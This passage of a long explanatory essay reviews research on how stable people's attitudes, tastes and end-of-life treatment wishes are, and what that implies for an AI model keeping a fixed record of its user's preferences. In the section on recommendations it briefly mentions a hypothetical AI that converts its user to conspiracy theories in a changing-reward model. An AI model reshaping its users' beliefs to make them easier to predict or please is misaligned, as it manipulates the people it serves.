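which is in the range where most of the GSS questions lie. Yet at that rate, true stability would fall to 0.90 after four years and to 0.60 after twenty. Measurement noise makes the older answer useful even when people are updating, because a second reading helps to cancel the errors in the first. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that error pushes φ towards 0.5. They also note that their method leaves out shifts that the whole population shares, though the simplest settled model, which allows no such shifts, still fitted 83% of the cases acceptably in their later paper.

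Studies using short panels find little lasting change, while those using long panels keep finding it after events such as major life transitions. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) set out to explain this difference using six long-running panels. It found strong support for the claim that people go on changing in lasting ways as they move through life. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated substantially from year to year. Most of the movement from one interview to the next is therefore probably temporary, as the short panels suggested, but the lasting changes can't be ignored over a lifetime.

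*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a preprint whose argument seems right, attributes the disagreement to researchers' practice of testing competing models against each other. Those models show whether people change, but measuring how much they change requires a different method. The preprint proposes a measure based on how much of the systematic variation in a panel comes from change. A later version says researchers agree that people sometimes change substantially, but that most attitudes and practices show low rates of lasting change in adulthood.

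People with a settled disposition may also lack a durable opinion, since they can construct much the same answer each time someone asks, as they may do with questions about risk. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, a dissertation, examines 544 questions from ten panels to estimate how many settled answers are durable opinions and how many are temporary constructions. The three-wave test can't separate the two, since φ is 0.5 for both, but the consistency of people's answers is a more useful guide. In the GSS panels, people answered questions about abortion quite consistently, but their answers about how much the government should spend on particular things varied a good deal, so a single answer about spending is a poor basis for a fixed target.

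### Averaging old answers or trusting the latest

The two models call for opposite ways of maintaining a target. If Ruth's disposition is settled, the assistant should keep all her answers and average them with equal weight. At a reliability of 0.7, one answer correlates with her underlying position at 0.84, and the average of four correlates with it at 0.95. An assistant that kept only her latest answer would replace one noisy answer with another and never get more accurate. A target fixed on one answer is no worse after four years than after two, and one fixed on the average of several early answers should stay accurate for as long as the disposition lasts.

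If a person changes her mind, averaging her answers can produce a position she never held. Suppose she opposed gay marriage in 2006 and 2008 and supported it in 2010 and 2012. An assistant that averaged those answers would treat her as neutral and be wrong in all four years. It should use her latest answer instead, and a target fixed at the start goes out of date as fast as her views change.

For most of the GSS questions, the last two answers should get similar weight. A φ of 0.56 means giving the last answer 56% of the weight and the one before it 44%, which is close to a plain average. Over a few years, averaging is therefore the better default for most moral and political attitudes, with more weight on recent answers for party membership, religious practice and any issue undergoing public upheaval. Over decades, the oldest answers should count for less on every topic, because slow changes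 add up.

The assistant can't tell from a single changed answer which case it is dealing with. Vaisey and Kiley advise assuming that a change will not be permanent, and in the abortion example, 43% of those who changed had gone back by the next interview. If Ruth gives a new answer to a question she has answered the same way for years, the assistant should ask her again a few weeks later before dropping the old answer.

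## Everyday tastes and recommendation models trained on old data

Most of what an assistant does for Ruth, such as picking music, ordering groceries and suggesting films, depends on her tastes and involves no moral or political questions. Streaming services and shops record what people play and buy, so researchers can study how long tastes last without asking anyone to remember what they liked ten years ago. Developers can also use these records to test a fixed target directly. They train a recommendation system on data up to one date, leave it unchanged, and count how often it is right a week or three years later.

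### How long tastes last

Some of the evidence covering the longest periods is about brands of packaged goods. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, combined people's purchases with their life histories. Because some shoppers had moved from elsewhere, the researchers could separate the effect of shoppers' pasts from the effect of what local shops offered. Brand preferences were highly persistent and explained 40% of the variation in brands' market shares between places. Brands may be an easy case for persistence, though, because someone who buys the same coffee every time never finds out whether she would now prefer another.

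Adults seem to have some preference for music from their adolescence. In *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019), Spotify users of all ages mostly played new or recent music. After adjusting for that, the researchers also found an affinity for music released when listeners were 10 to 20 years old, or roughly 1968 to 1978 for someone who was sixty in 2018. *Universality of preference behaviors in online music-listener bipartite networks* (2022) reports that older users of a Chinese streaming service also preferred older songs, and that sensitivity to music peaked at about age 13. Both studies compare people of different ages, so they can't show whether the sixty-year-old kept playing those songs throughout or returned to them after decades of listening to other music.

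According to the University of Primorska's summary, *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj and colleagues, 2025) used 15 years of listening records from more than 40,000 users of Last.fm, a site that logs what people play. Listening widened as people entered adulthood and later narrowed. *Does Musical Taste Narrow with Age?* (Nautilus, 2025) describes older listeners' exploration of music as guided more by their personal histories. If so, a record of an older person's listening should stay useful for longer than a teenager's, as with values and traits.

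A person's interest in novelty may be a poor guide to how fast their tastes change. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) found that people who said they were more interested in unfamiliar music had more varied tastes, but their tastes were about as stable over time as other people's. The study defined long-term preferences over a six-month window, so it could have missed differences that emerge more slowly.

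*Headphones on the wire* (2017) points out that listening records can't show whether the user was listening, or even in the room, when a song played.

### Scoring an old model on later behaviour

Researchers usually test a recommendation system by training it on part of a log of people's choices and measuring how well its suggestions match the rest. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, point out that this gives only a snapshot of performance. To see how a model's performance changes over time, researchers have to split the log by date, train the model on everything before the split, and test it on each later period in turn without retraining it.

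A model's score can rise or fall because of the days it was tested on, so measuring the effect of old training data requires a comparison. *Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms* (2019) scored one copy of each model without retraining and another that was retrained after each day. The copies that weren't retrained were sometimes more accurate on the second day than on the first, presumably because some days are easier to predict.

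*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a paper from Spotify, covers much longer periods. It uses the music and podcast histories of about 10,000 people and trains a model on data from 2015 up to 1 January 2022. The model ranks the items a person might play next. If the item she actually plays is among the top ten, the ranking score is

1 ÷ log₂(position + 1)

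so a correct first suggestion scores 1, a correct third suggestion scores 0.5, and anything below tenth place scores 0. The table gives the unchanged model's results as a share of its initial performance.

| Time after training ended | Ranking score | Next item in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 month | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1 year | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 3 years | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The ranking score fell 3% in the first week, and 88% of it was left after a year. If it had kept falling 3% a week, only about a fifth would have been left. As with the Dutch values, much of the early loss didn't build up. Unlike the Dutch correlations, though, the score kept falling, by about 11% a year between the first year and the third. The paper describes some of its test periods as running "up to" a year, so the 88% may be an average over the year, with a lower score by the end.

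The model stayed fixed, but it made each prediction from the person's preceding plays, which were recent during the test. An assistant working only from a list of what Ruth played before 2022 would probably have done worse. On the other hand, the model represents each track only by an identification number, so it has no information about songs released after its training ended. Some of its loss would have occurred even if everyone's taste had stayed the same.

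Retraining the model every six months on a fifth of the new data recovered much of the loss. A fifth picked at random closed 38% of the gap to full retraining after one year and 42% after three. A fifth made up of varied histories that resembled the latest month's listening closed 72% and 78%.

Other retraining results are harder to interpret. In *Time to Split* (2025), retraining on later data raised one accuracy score for beauty products by 82%, from 0.022 to 0.040. Both scores are low, and the retrained model also had more data to learn from, so the improvement may not mean that tastes had changed much.

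Companies mostly avoid the problem by retraining often. *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (2026) examined which pieces of information mattered most to three large models. The rankings of the top 100 correlated at 0.85 to 0.92 after one month and 0.67 to 0.81 after two. According to the paper, this change should not cause trouble because companies redeploy such systems far more often than monthly.

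### What Koren found in the Netflix ratings

An old recommendation model can lose accuracy because the catalogue has new items, the person wants something different in a new season or situation, her taste has changed, or the recommendations themselves have changed what she likes or tries. The Spotify paper mentions the first three causes but doesn't measure them separately. The classic attempt to separate such causes is seventeen years old.

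Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, used more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between 1999 and 2005. Netflix had released them for a competition to predict ratings from one to five stars. Koren's simplest model adds three numbers. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe rates films 0.3 lower than other people do, the prediction for Joe and *Titanic* is

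3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9

He then let parts of the sum change over time and measured the typical error on each person's later ratings using root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

| What the model allows to change | Error in stars | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 | |
| Each film's average rating | 0.9771 | 0.0028 |
| Also each person's generosity, gradually | 0.9731 | 0.0040 |
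| Also each person's generosity on a single day | 0.9605 | 0.0126 |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from the single-day effects. Koren found that a person's ratings on a single day tended to cluster around one value. He suggests this could reflect the person's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another household member using the account.

None of these changes is a change of taste. If Joe starts giving every film half a star less, he will still pick the same film to watch. Koren therefore built a fuller model in which a person's liking for different kinds of film can also change. He describes each film and person by a set of factors estimated from the ratings, such as comedy versus drama. With 200 factors, the error fell from 0.8911 to 0.8799 when he allowed for change over time. Even with only 20 factors, the model that allowed for change had a lower error (0.8891)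 than the 200-factor model that didn't. But the models that allowed for change let people's generosity, films' popularity and taste all vary at once, so these errors don't show how much of the improvement came from taste.

Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight. Predictions improved as he reduced the discount and were best with none at all, even though people did change. He explains that much of a person's old taste persists, and that old ratings also help the model learn which films the same people tend to like. Learning those links takes ratings from many people, so that benefit wouldn't help an assistant that knows only Ruth. But the persistence of old taste supports keeping her old answers when new ones arrive, as with most political attitudes.

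### Other ways to separate the causes

Koren looked for seasonal and day-of-week patterns in the film ratings and found none that improved the predictions much. That result may not carry over to music or food, where demand for some things, such as Christmas songs, is seasonal.

The clearest evidence on new items comes from Google Discover, a personalised feed of things to read. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a filter that removes an item when a newer one has superseded it or when it has lost its relevance with age, as last week's match preview has even for a reader who still likes football. Over a two-year deployment, the filter cut users' reports of stale content by 54.9% by judging the items, without any new information about readers' tastes.

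*SCaLRec* (2026) comes closer to isolating change in the person. Using records of visits to places, it gave recommendation systems an older stored description of each user while keeping the list of places to choose from the same. Accuracy fell steadily as the description aged, and fell faster when the list was also out of date. The old description also leaves out what the user has just been doing, so the test still mixes lasting taste with immediate needs.

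The effect of the recommendations is hardest to isolate, because a log from one system doesn't record what someone would have chosen without it. At Netflix, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 to above 3.6 stars in early 2004. Based on his model, Koren attributed part of the rise to a steadily improving match between people and films. Netflix's suggestions drove 60% of its rentals, so people probably had the same tastes as before but were watching films that suited them better. Koren also found that people suddenly became more generous in their ratings overall, which he couldn't explain.

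To detect a change in taste itself, researchers need an experiment that gives different people different recommendations and follows them long enough to see whether the effects last. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) addresses this question with a longitudinal study. Without such a comparison, researchers could mistake a system that had changed its users, like the AI that converts Bob to conspiracy theories in the changing-reward model, for one that had only learned to predict them well.

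### Whether assistants notice a changed preference

Unlike a film recommender, an assistant based on a language model may have the whole conversation in which Ruth's life changed and still follow her old preference. *HorizonBench* tests for this with 4,245 multiple-choice questions. One of its generated users is a restaurant owner who likes to hear stories when she needs encouragement, but after upheavals in her life prefers a step-by-step plan. Her old preference is one of the four wrong answers.

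Across 25 models, average accuracy was 27.9% when the preference had stayed the same and 25.1% when it had changed. Wrong answers matched the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if errors had been spread evenly. The change lowered accuracy only slightly, and most of the difficulty was in working out any preference from six months of conversation. The scores are also low because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

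Among newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 28.5% of 200 questions about changed preferences, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding a sentence to those conversations in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 percentage points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. If Ruth's preferences change, she would therefore do better to tell her assistant directly than to mention the event behind the change and expect it to infer the rest.

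A language model invented these changes, so the researchers also measured how real people's everyday preferences changed. They followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about their preferences on topics such as spicy food, crowds and exercise. Each participant also described a planned new experience and rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

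Rating noise could account for much of this apparently rapid change. If 13% of ratings moved that far by chance, independently of each other, about 18% of events would meet the definition without having had any effect. It would be useful to compare these results with the ratings around events that were cancelled or postponed. The researchers recorded which events those were but don't report the comparison. Also, nearly all the participants were under 40, and most worked in data annotation or AI training.

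*PairPref* (2026) tests for the opposite mistake, which is inferring that a preference has changed when it hasn't. It has 1,227 pairs of situations covering 45 preferences. The preference remains valid in both situations of a pair but should guide the reply in only one. For example, someone who loves spicy food may still want a mild dish for a guest, and an assistant that recorded this as a change of taste would suggest the wrong food the next time she wanted dinner for herself.

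### One song and a kind of music

Ruth may play a new song every day for a week and be tired of it by Sunday. If a recommendation system treats this as a change of taste, it will stop suggesting similar songs, but if it ignores that she has stopped listening, it will keep playing her the same one. Her taste need not have changed. Her recent listening is a circumstance, and the same taste can make the song unwelcome today and welcome in a month.

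The listeners' affinity for the music of their teens suggests that the taste behind the song can last far longer. The brand evidence shows that even a taste for a particular product can persist, although few people want a fourth cup of coffee right after the third. A fixed target for everyday tastes should therefore record the kinds of thing Ruth likes and the products she keeps going back to. The assistant should keep a separate record of what she has had lately and update it every day.

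## Medical instructions written in advance and applied years later

An advance directive is a form in which a person records her wishes about medical treatment, so that other people can act on them later if she can't speak for herself. It is the closest thing in current practice to a target fixed at the start. If she is unconscious in hospital and someone has to decide whether a ventilator should keep her alive, the best record of her wishes may be a form she signed ten years earlier.

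### How a directive works

There are two kinds of advance directive, and many people combine them. A living will gives instructions, for example to withhold a feeding tube or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR, the attempt to restart a stopped heart). A durable power of attorney for health care names a proxy, often a relative, to make the decisions. Both normally take effect only when the patient can no longer decide for herself, and until then doctors have to ask her.

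In *Enough*, a well-known attack on living wills, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) point out that to apply a living will, someone has to judge whether the patient has lost the ability to decide, whether the situation described in the document has arisen, and what the document requires.

While she is competent, she can replace the form with a new one. Once it takes effect, nobody can ask her again, and asking again was the obvious way to keep Ruth's assistant up to date.

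### How often treatment wishes change

Reviews of the research seem to contradict each other. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covers 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients, and in ten of them more than half of the patients had changed their wishes.

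Much of the difference may come from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as changed if her answer moved even once during a study, and some studies asked as many as seven times. Suppose that a patient's underlying wish never changes, but each time she answers a yes-or-no question there is a 10% chance that a bad night or a misreading produces the opposite answer. If researchers ask her n times, the probability that her answers differ at least once is

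1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ

which is 18% for two interviews and 52% for seven.

The newer studies fit this pattern. Among the 15 better-quality studies, the share of patients who changed their wishes was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment, but it did not vary with the length of the study. If wishes drifted steadily, longer studies should have found more change, so much of the change was probably temporary, as it was in the Dutch values. Murali and colleagues interpret the same result as a sign that wishes are highly dynamic and follow patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis. Both interpretations could be right, and even a temporary wish matters if the decision is made while the patient holds it.

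Reviewers can even disagree about a single study. One study assessed heart-failure patients twice over six years. Murali and colleagues cite it as an example of little change, because fewer than a quarter of the patients had changed their goals. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* cites it as evidence of considerable shifts over time.

### Physicians asked again after three years

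Physicians should know better than most people what they are accepting or refusing. In *Stability of preferences for end-of-life treatment after 3 years of follow-up*, Wittink, Morales and colleagues (2008) studied 818 physicians who answered the same questionnaire in 1999 and 2002. The physicians had graduated from Johns Hopkins between 1948 and 1964, and their average age at the start was 69. According to NEJM Clinician, they had to imagine having permanent brain damage that left them unable to recognise people or speak understandably, but that was not terminal and might last a long time.

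The researchers sorted the physicians into three groups by how much treatment they wanted. The group sizes in the table come from *Advance directives, medical conditions, and preferences for end-of-life care among physicians*, by Gallo, Abshire and colleagues, which used up to four surveys of physicians from the same classes between 1999 and 2011.

| Group | What its members wanted | Share of physicians | In the same group after three years |
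|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | most treatments | 14% | 41% |
| Intermediate | fluids and antibiotics, but little else | 25% | 50% |
| Least aggressive | almost no treatment | 61% | 80% |

These figures imply that about two-thirds of the physicians were in the same group both times. Each group stayed the same size because as many physicians joined it as left it.

Refusals lasted longest, partly because they were so common. If the physicians had chosen their groups at random in 2002, in the same overall proportions, 61% of the refusers would have stayed in their group, compared with 14% of those who wanted the most treatment. The actual figures were 80% and 41%, which are about half and a third of the way from those chance levels to 100%. Refusals were therefore more stable even after allowing for how common they were, but by less than the raw figures suggest. A doctor reading a three-year-old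 form still needs the raw figures, because they show how often the choice would still stand. A refusal would stand about four times out of five, and a request for nearly everything about two times out of five.

In the longer study, physicians moved between groups at rates that did not vary over time, even though the last two surveys were six years apart and the others were three years apart. If the losses had compounded, the share of refusers still in their group would have fallen from 80% over three years to about 70% over six. The constant rates suggest that this didn't happen, although the study may have been too small to detect the difference.

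Neither age nor a decline in physical or mental health predicted which physicians would change their answers between 1999 and 2002. However, both times they were well enough to complete a questionnaire and were only imagining the brain damage. The results show how long an opinion about such a state lasts, but not whether someone living in it would share that opinion.

### Which wishes last, and whose

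Refusals also lasted longer in the general population. In *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2022) asked just over 600 older Americans in 2012 and again in 2018 whether they would want life-prolonging treatment at the end of a serious illness. One version of the question described severe pain, and the other described severe disability.

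| | Severe pain | Severe disability |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer after six years | 76% | 86% |
| Same answer, among those who first refused | 86% | 92% |
| Share of all older people accepting treatment in 2018 | 27% | 16% |

If the people who answered twice accepted treatment about as often as the national sample did, about half of those who wanted treatment in 2012 still wanted it in 2018. The comparison also includes only people who survived those six years, so it leaves out many of the people whose directives took effect.

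It is harder to say whether wishes about more severe conditions last longer. The higher agreement for disability partly reflects the larger majority who refused treatment. Judgements about extreme states can also change a good deal. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a summary of research by Lockhart, Ditto, Danks and others, reports on people who had rated a condition such as coma or chronic uncontrolled pain as worse than death. For four of the five most severe conditions, a quarter to a third of these people later rated the condition as better than death. Judgements also changed more when the interviews were further apart, a pattern the newer review did not find.

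Broad aims may be safer to record than specific treatments, although Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between broad goals and specific preferences. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80% consistently gave the same importance to comfort, independence, quality of life, supporting those close to them and staying out of hospital, but only 61% did so for extending life. Opinion on extending life was divided, whereas most people rated the other five aims as important, which again makes those answers look more stable.

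The apparent effect of a hospital stay on treatment wishes depends on whether researchers compare different people or follow the same ones. Auriemma and colleagues found that inpatients and seriously ill outpatients generally had more stable wishes than older adults without serious illness. In a study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, however, people wanted less life-sustaining treatment after a hospital stay and returned almost to their earlier level three to six months later. A directive written in the weeks after discharge could therefore record a temporary drop in how much treatment a person wants. But *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) reports that hospital stays made no difference to the stability of preferences among 85 older people in Granada, though illness and the death of a relative did. Over 18 months, 86% of them kept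 the same preferences.

In Auriemma and colleagues' review, people who had planned their care in advance had more stable wishes. Among the Johns Hopkins physicians, those without a directive were more likely to move towards the most treatment than towards the least (odds ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.45). It is more likely that people with settled views write directives than that writing one settles their views, because three randomised trials in the newer review found no link between a planning programme and later changes.

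### Fagerlin and Schneider's case against living wills

Fagerlin and Schneider accept for the sake of argument that doctors should carry out a patient's earlier wishes, but argue that living wills can't achieve this. They list five conditions for success: people must write a living will, know what they will want, and express it clearly, and the document must reach the decision-maker, who must understand and follow it. In the research they cite, only about 18% of Americans had a living will. That low uptake doesn't show whether existing living wills work, so the other four conditions matter more for a fixed AI target.

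People choose in advance among treatments they barely understand. For instance, they greatly overestimate how often CPR works. Their choices also depend on the wording. In one study, 201 elderly people accepted a treatment 12% of the time when the description was negative, 18% when it used the wording of an existing directive, and 30% when it was positive. Seventy-seven percent changed their minds at least once between descriptions of the same case. Nothing had happened to them in between, so their answers on a form with any one of these wordings would partly reflect the wording.

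A meta-analysis of 11 studies found that 71% of preferences for life-sustaining treatment stayed the same over time. Among 18 women in a natural childbirth class, preferences shifted towards avoiding pain when active labour began, then back towards avoiding anaesthesia after the birth. An instruction written before labour would have matched the women's views a month after the birth but gone against what they wanted during labour.

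The usual proposal is to review directives periodically. Wittink and colleagues recommend this most for people who want aggressive treatment or have no directive, whose wishes were the most likely to change or to move towards more treatment. Review would update a directive for lasting changes that happened before the last review. Patients can't be relied on to ask for one because, as Fagerlin and Schneider note, people have trouble recognising that their views have changed. A fixed date would work better, preferably not soon after a hospital stay. Review also doesn't correct for the effect of the form's wording on patients' choices, unless the form describes each treatment in more than one way.

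The 71% is also an average of very different wishes, and the refusals of a clear majority are much more stable than that. Fagerlin and Schneider conclude that governments and hospitals shouldn't press everybody to sign a living will, but they could imagine recommending one to someone whose medical situation is plain, whose crisis is near and whose preferences are specific and strong.

When Schneider asked people what was in their living wills, they typically answered only, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

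Early advance-directive forms were too general to settle any decision. Later forms covered so many specific treatments that few people could follow them. Still later ones recorded the patient's overall values, so someone else had to work out what those values implied about a treatment such as antibiotics. Fagerlin and Schneider compare writing these instructions to drafting a statute, where even experts can't foresee every case and leave the rest to judges.

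Like a judge, a proxy can interpret a general wish once the facts are known, which is why many forms combine instructions with a power of attorney. Linda Emanuel, a defender of living wills, says living wills also help doctors and patients talk about dying. But recorded conversations about directives had a median length of 5.6 minutes, and the doctor spoke for 3.9 of them.

**Getting the document to the bedside.** Researchers checked the hospital charts of 182 patients who had completed a living will, and only 16% of the charts contained it. Fagerlin and Schneider consider this the easiest problem with living wills to fix, but too expensive to be worth fixing. Shared electronic records should have weakened the cost objection since 2004, and it hardly applies to an AI system that stores its own target.

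Relatives predict a patient's treatment choices correctly about 70% of the time. In a randomised trial, being able to consult the patient's living will did not make relatives more accurate, even when they had discussed it with the patient just beforehand. A similar study found that living wills didn't help patients' regular doctors predict better either, but did help emergency doctors who had never met the patients. A living will may therefore be most useful to someone who doesn't know the patient. A newly installed AI assistant would be in a similar position because it wouldn't know its user.

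Even a clear instruction may be applied too late to affect treatment. Doctors and families tended to treat living wills as irrelevant until the patient had no hope of recovery, and by then further treatment looked pointless anyway.

### Proxies, relatives' guesses and software

Fagerlin and Schneider would keep the power of attorney and drop the living will, because a proxy knows things at the time of the decision that the patient could not have known in advance. But in the figures they cite, relatives guess a patient's wishes correctly about 70% of the time, and old preferences still hold about 71% of the time. These figures come from different studies, so they don't show which method is more accurate, but they give no reason to expect a proxy's guess to match the patient's wishes much more often than an old living will does.

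In two large American studies, 71% and 78% of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor instead of having their own preferences followed. Accuracy may therefore not be what patients want most from a proxy. If a relative chooses differently than a patient with this preference would have, the relative has still done what the patient asked.

Bioethicists have also proposed software that would predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of similar people. In the American survey, a crude prediction that everyone would refuse treatment would have been right in 2018 for about 73% of older people in the pain scenario and 84% in the disability scenario. People's own answers from six years earlier matched their 2018 answers 76% and 86% of the time, only two or three percentage points better. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Life‐Prolonging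 Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, found that 69% of 5,373 older people would refuse treatment in both scenarios.

However, the crude rule is wrong about every patient who wants treatment, while the old answers would have identified many of them. This difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy, but it matters because if doctors wrongly withhold treatment and the patient dies, they can't ask the patient again.

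### Earlier and present wishes in dementia

So far, a directive has counted as out of date when the person no longer agrees with it. Philosophers and lawyers dispute whether that is the right test for people with dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who could no longer follow the books she read but seemed remarkably happy. He asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia.

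He thinks they should respect the document. Margo still has what he calls experiential interests, such as enjoying her day. She also has critical interests, which come from her convictions about what makes her life as a whole a good one, and she keeps these even when she can no longer think about them. On his account, her last competent judgement stands because dementia has taken away her ability to make a new judgement of that kind, rather than leading her to reconsider.

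The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people don't plan their lives around such convictions, and that a healthy person may misjudge what life with dementia will be like. Unlike other patients, Margo can't discover such a mistake and change her instructions. Dresser also questions whether the earlier Margo has the authority to decide for someone whose memories and concerns have changed so much. She would treat Margo because Margo is enjoying her life now.

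On Dworkin's view, then, the target is still current because nothing with the same authority has replaced it, while on Dresser's view it may no longer be the right target even if Margo never objects to it. A retest correlation can't resolve their disagreement, which is about whether her later answers should count.

If patients' present wishes should count, somebody has to find out what they are. In *Preferences and Life Evaluations of Older Adults With and Without Dementia*, Carpenter, Kissel and Lee compared people's answers about their care after a week and after a year, and asked their spouses to predict the answers. Consistency and spouses' accuracy were moderate to good overall but lower for people with dementia, and individuals varied widely. A proxy could therefore learn some patients' present wishes by asking more than once, but would have to infer others' wishes from how they respond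 to their care.

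## Whether people foresee their own change: the end-of-history illusion

Someone filling in an advance directive, or setting up an assistant as Ruth did, could avoid a lot of trouble by saying how long each instruction is likely to hold. Ruth might expect her wish for security to last twenty years and her willingness to work evenings to last two. Her assistant could then set a date to ask her about each one again. This works only if people can foresee how they will change.

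Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued in *The End of History Illusion* that people mostly can't foresee their own change. Across six studies with more than 19,000 people, adults of every age thought they had changed a lot in the past ten years but would change much less in the next ten. They named this the *end-of-history illusion* because people seemed to think their personal history had just finished.

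Economists had already described something similar under the name *projection bias*. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, credit Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, who in 2003 described a systematic tendency to overestimate how far one's present preferences will persist. A simple way to write the idea is

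forecast = (1 − α) × future preference + α × present preference

where α is 0 for someone with perfect foresight and 1 for someone who assumes she will always want what she wants now. Suppose Ruth rates a four-day week at 3 out of 10 today and will rate it at 8 in ten years. With an α of 0.6 she forecasts a 5. She gets the direction right but foresees only two of the five points.

### Predictors and reporters

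In the first study, 7,519 people aged 18 to 68 rated their own personalities on a ten-item questionnaire. They came from the website of a French television programme about happiness, and four-fifths of them were women. Quoidbach and colleagues then randomly assigned each person to fill it in again either as they would have done ten years earlier (the reporters) or as they expected to do ten years later (the predictors). For each of the Big Five traits, the researchers took the absolute difference between the two sets of answers, then averaged the five differences.

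They then compared predictors of one age with reporters ten years older. An 18-year-old predictor and a 28-year-old reporter both describe the decade between 18 and 28, one in advance and one afterwards. If foresight and memory were perfect, and the two generations changed at the same rate, predictors and reporters would describe the same amount of change on average. The predictors expected less change than the reporters remembered, and the gap was about the same size in all age groups.

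Two more studies made the same comparison for values and for favourite things. The gap in the last column is roughly twice the regression coefficient that Quoidbach and colleagues published, because they coded the two groups as 1 and −1.

| Subject | People | What they answered | Remembered minus predicted change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | ratings on the Big Five | 0.28 |
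| Values | 2,717 | importance of ten of Schwartz's values | 0.92 |
| Favourite things | 7,130 | whether their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and their best friend, were or would be different | 0.38 |

Older people remembered and predicted less change than younger people did. For values and favourite things, the gap between remembered and predicted change also narrowed with age, but it persisted among people over 50.

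The last study measured the illusion in money. Quoidbach and colleagues asked 170 American internet workers what they would pay to see a band play. Some named their current favourite band and said how much they would pay today to see it in ten years. Their average was $129. The others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. Their average was $80. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay by 61% for the chance to indulge a current preference later.

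Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, thinks the comparison is unfair. People looking back know whether the band's later albums were any good and may have seen it play several times since, while people looking ahead can't know any of this. The $49 difference therefore mixes changed taste with new information about the band, and both dollar amounts were hypothetical. An assistant that bought the $129 ticket would still probably have overspent, whether the difference came from taste or information.

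### Memory, best guesses and noise

The 2013 studies compare how much some people predict they will change with how much other people remember changing. If people exaggerate their past change, the predictions might be right.

Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated this and used data from 3,808 adults in the Midlife in the United States survey who had rated their personalities twice, about ten years apart. They calculated an intraclass correlation, which resembles an ordinary correlation but also falls if scores move up or down as a group. It was 0.52 between the Americans' two sets of ratings. In the French sample, it was 0.51 between present and remembered personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People seemed to remember accurately how much they had changed, but they predicted too little future change.

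The comparison is weaker than the close match suggests, because it compares French television viewers with Americans who answered a different questionnaire. The 0.52 is also far below the 0.82 that the Replication Index blog gives for traits over ten years in the same American survey. Shifts in average scores could explain only a little of that difference, so most of it probably comes from how the two analyses handled measurement error. Measured against 0.82, the French forecasters expected too much change.

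Quoidbach and colleagues also used the favourite-things study to address the worry about memory. People may misjudge how extraverted they were ten years ago, but they are less likely to forget who their best friend was. Jarrett points out that the researchers cite no data on how well people remember such things. The assumption seems reasonable for friends, but perhaps less so for holidays.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which is about what a forecast is. Suppose Ruth scores 4 on extraversion and is certain that in ten years she will score either 3 or 5, with equal probability. Her best guess is 4, so the study records that she predicts no change. After ten years she will have changed by a whole point, and as a reporter she would say so. If c is her score now, F is her future score and E is the average over everything that might happen, then

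|E(F) − c| = 0, but E|F − c| = 1

The study collected the first quantity from predictors and the second from reporters. The first can never be larger than the second, so predictors would appear to expect less change than reporters remember even if every predictor knew exactly how changeable people are. Ellenberg called this "a bad mistake, and one which kills a big chunk of the paper", and the statistics blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) found his criticisms valid.

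Another result in the original paper answers most of this objection. Quoidbach and colleagues asked a further 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the past ten years and how much they would change over the next ten. Nobody had to name a direction, and people still expected less change than those ten years older remembered. The objection may still partly hold, because someone could answer by picturing her most likely future self and noticing that it looks familiar. The question is also too vague to check the answers against measured change.

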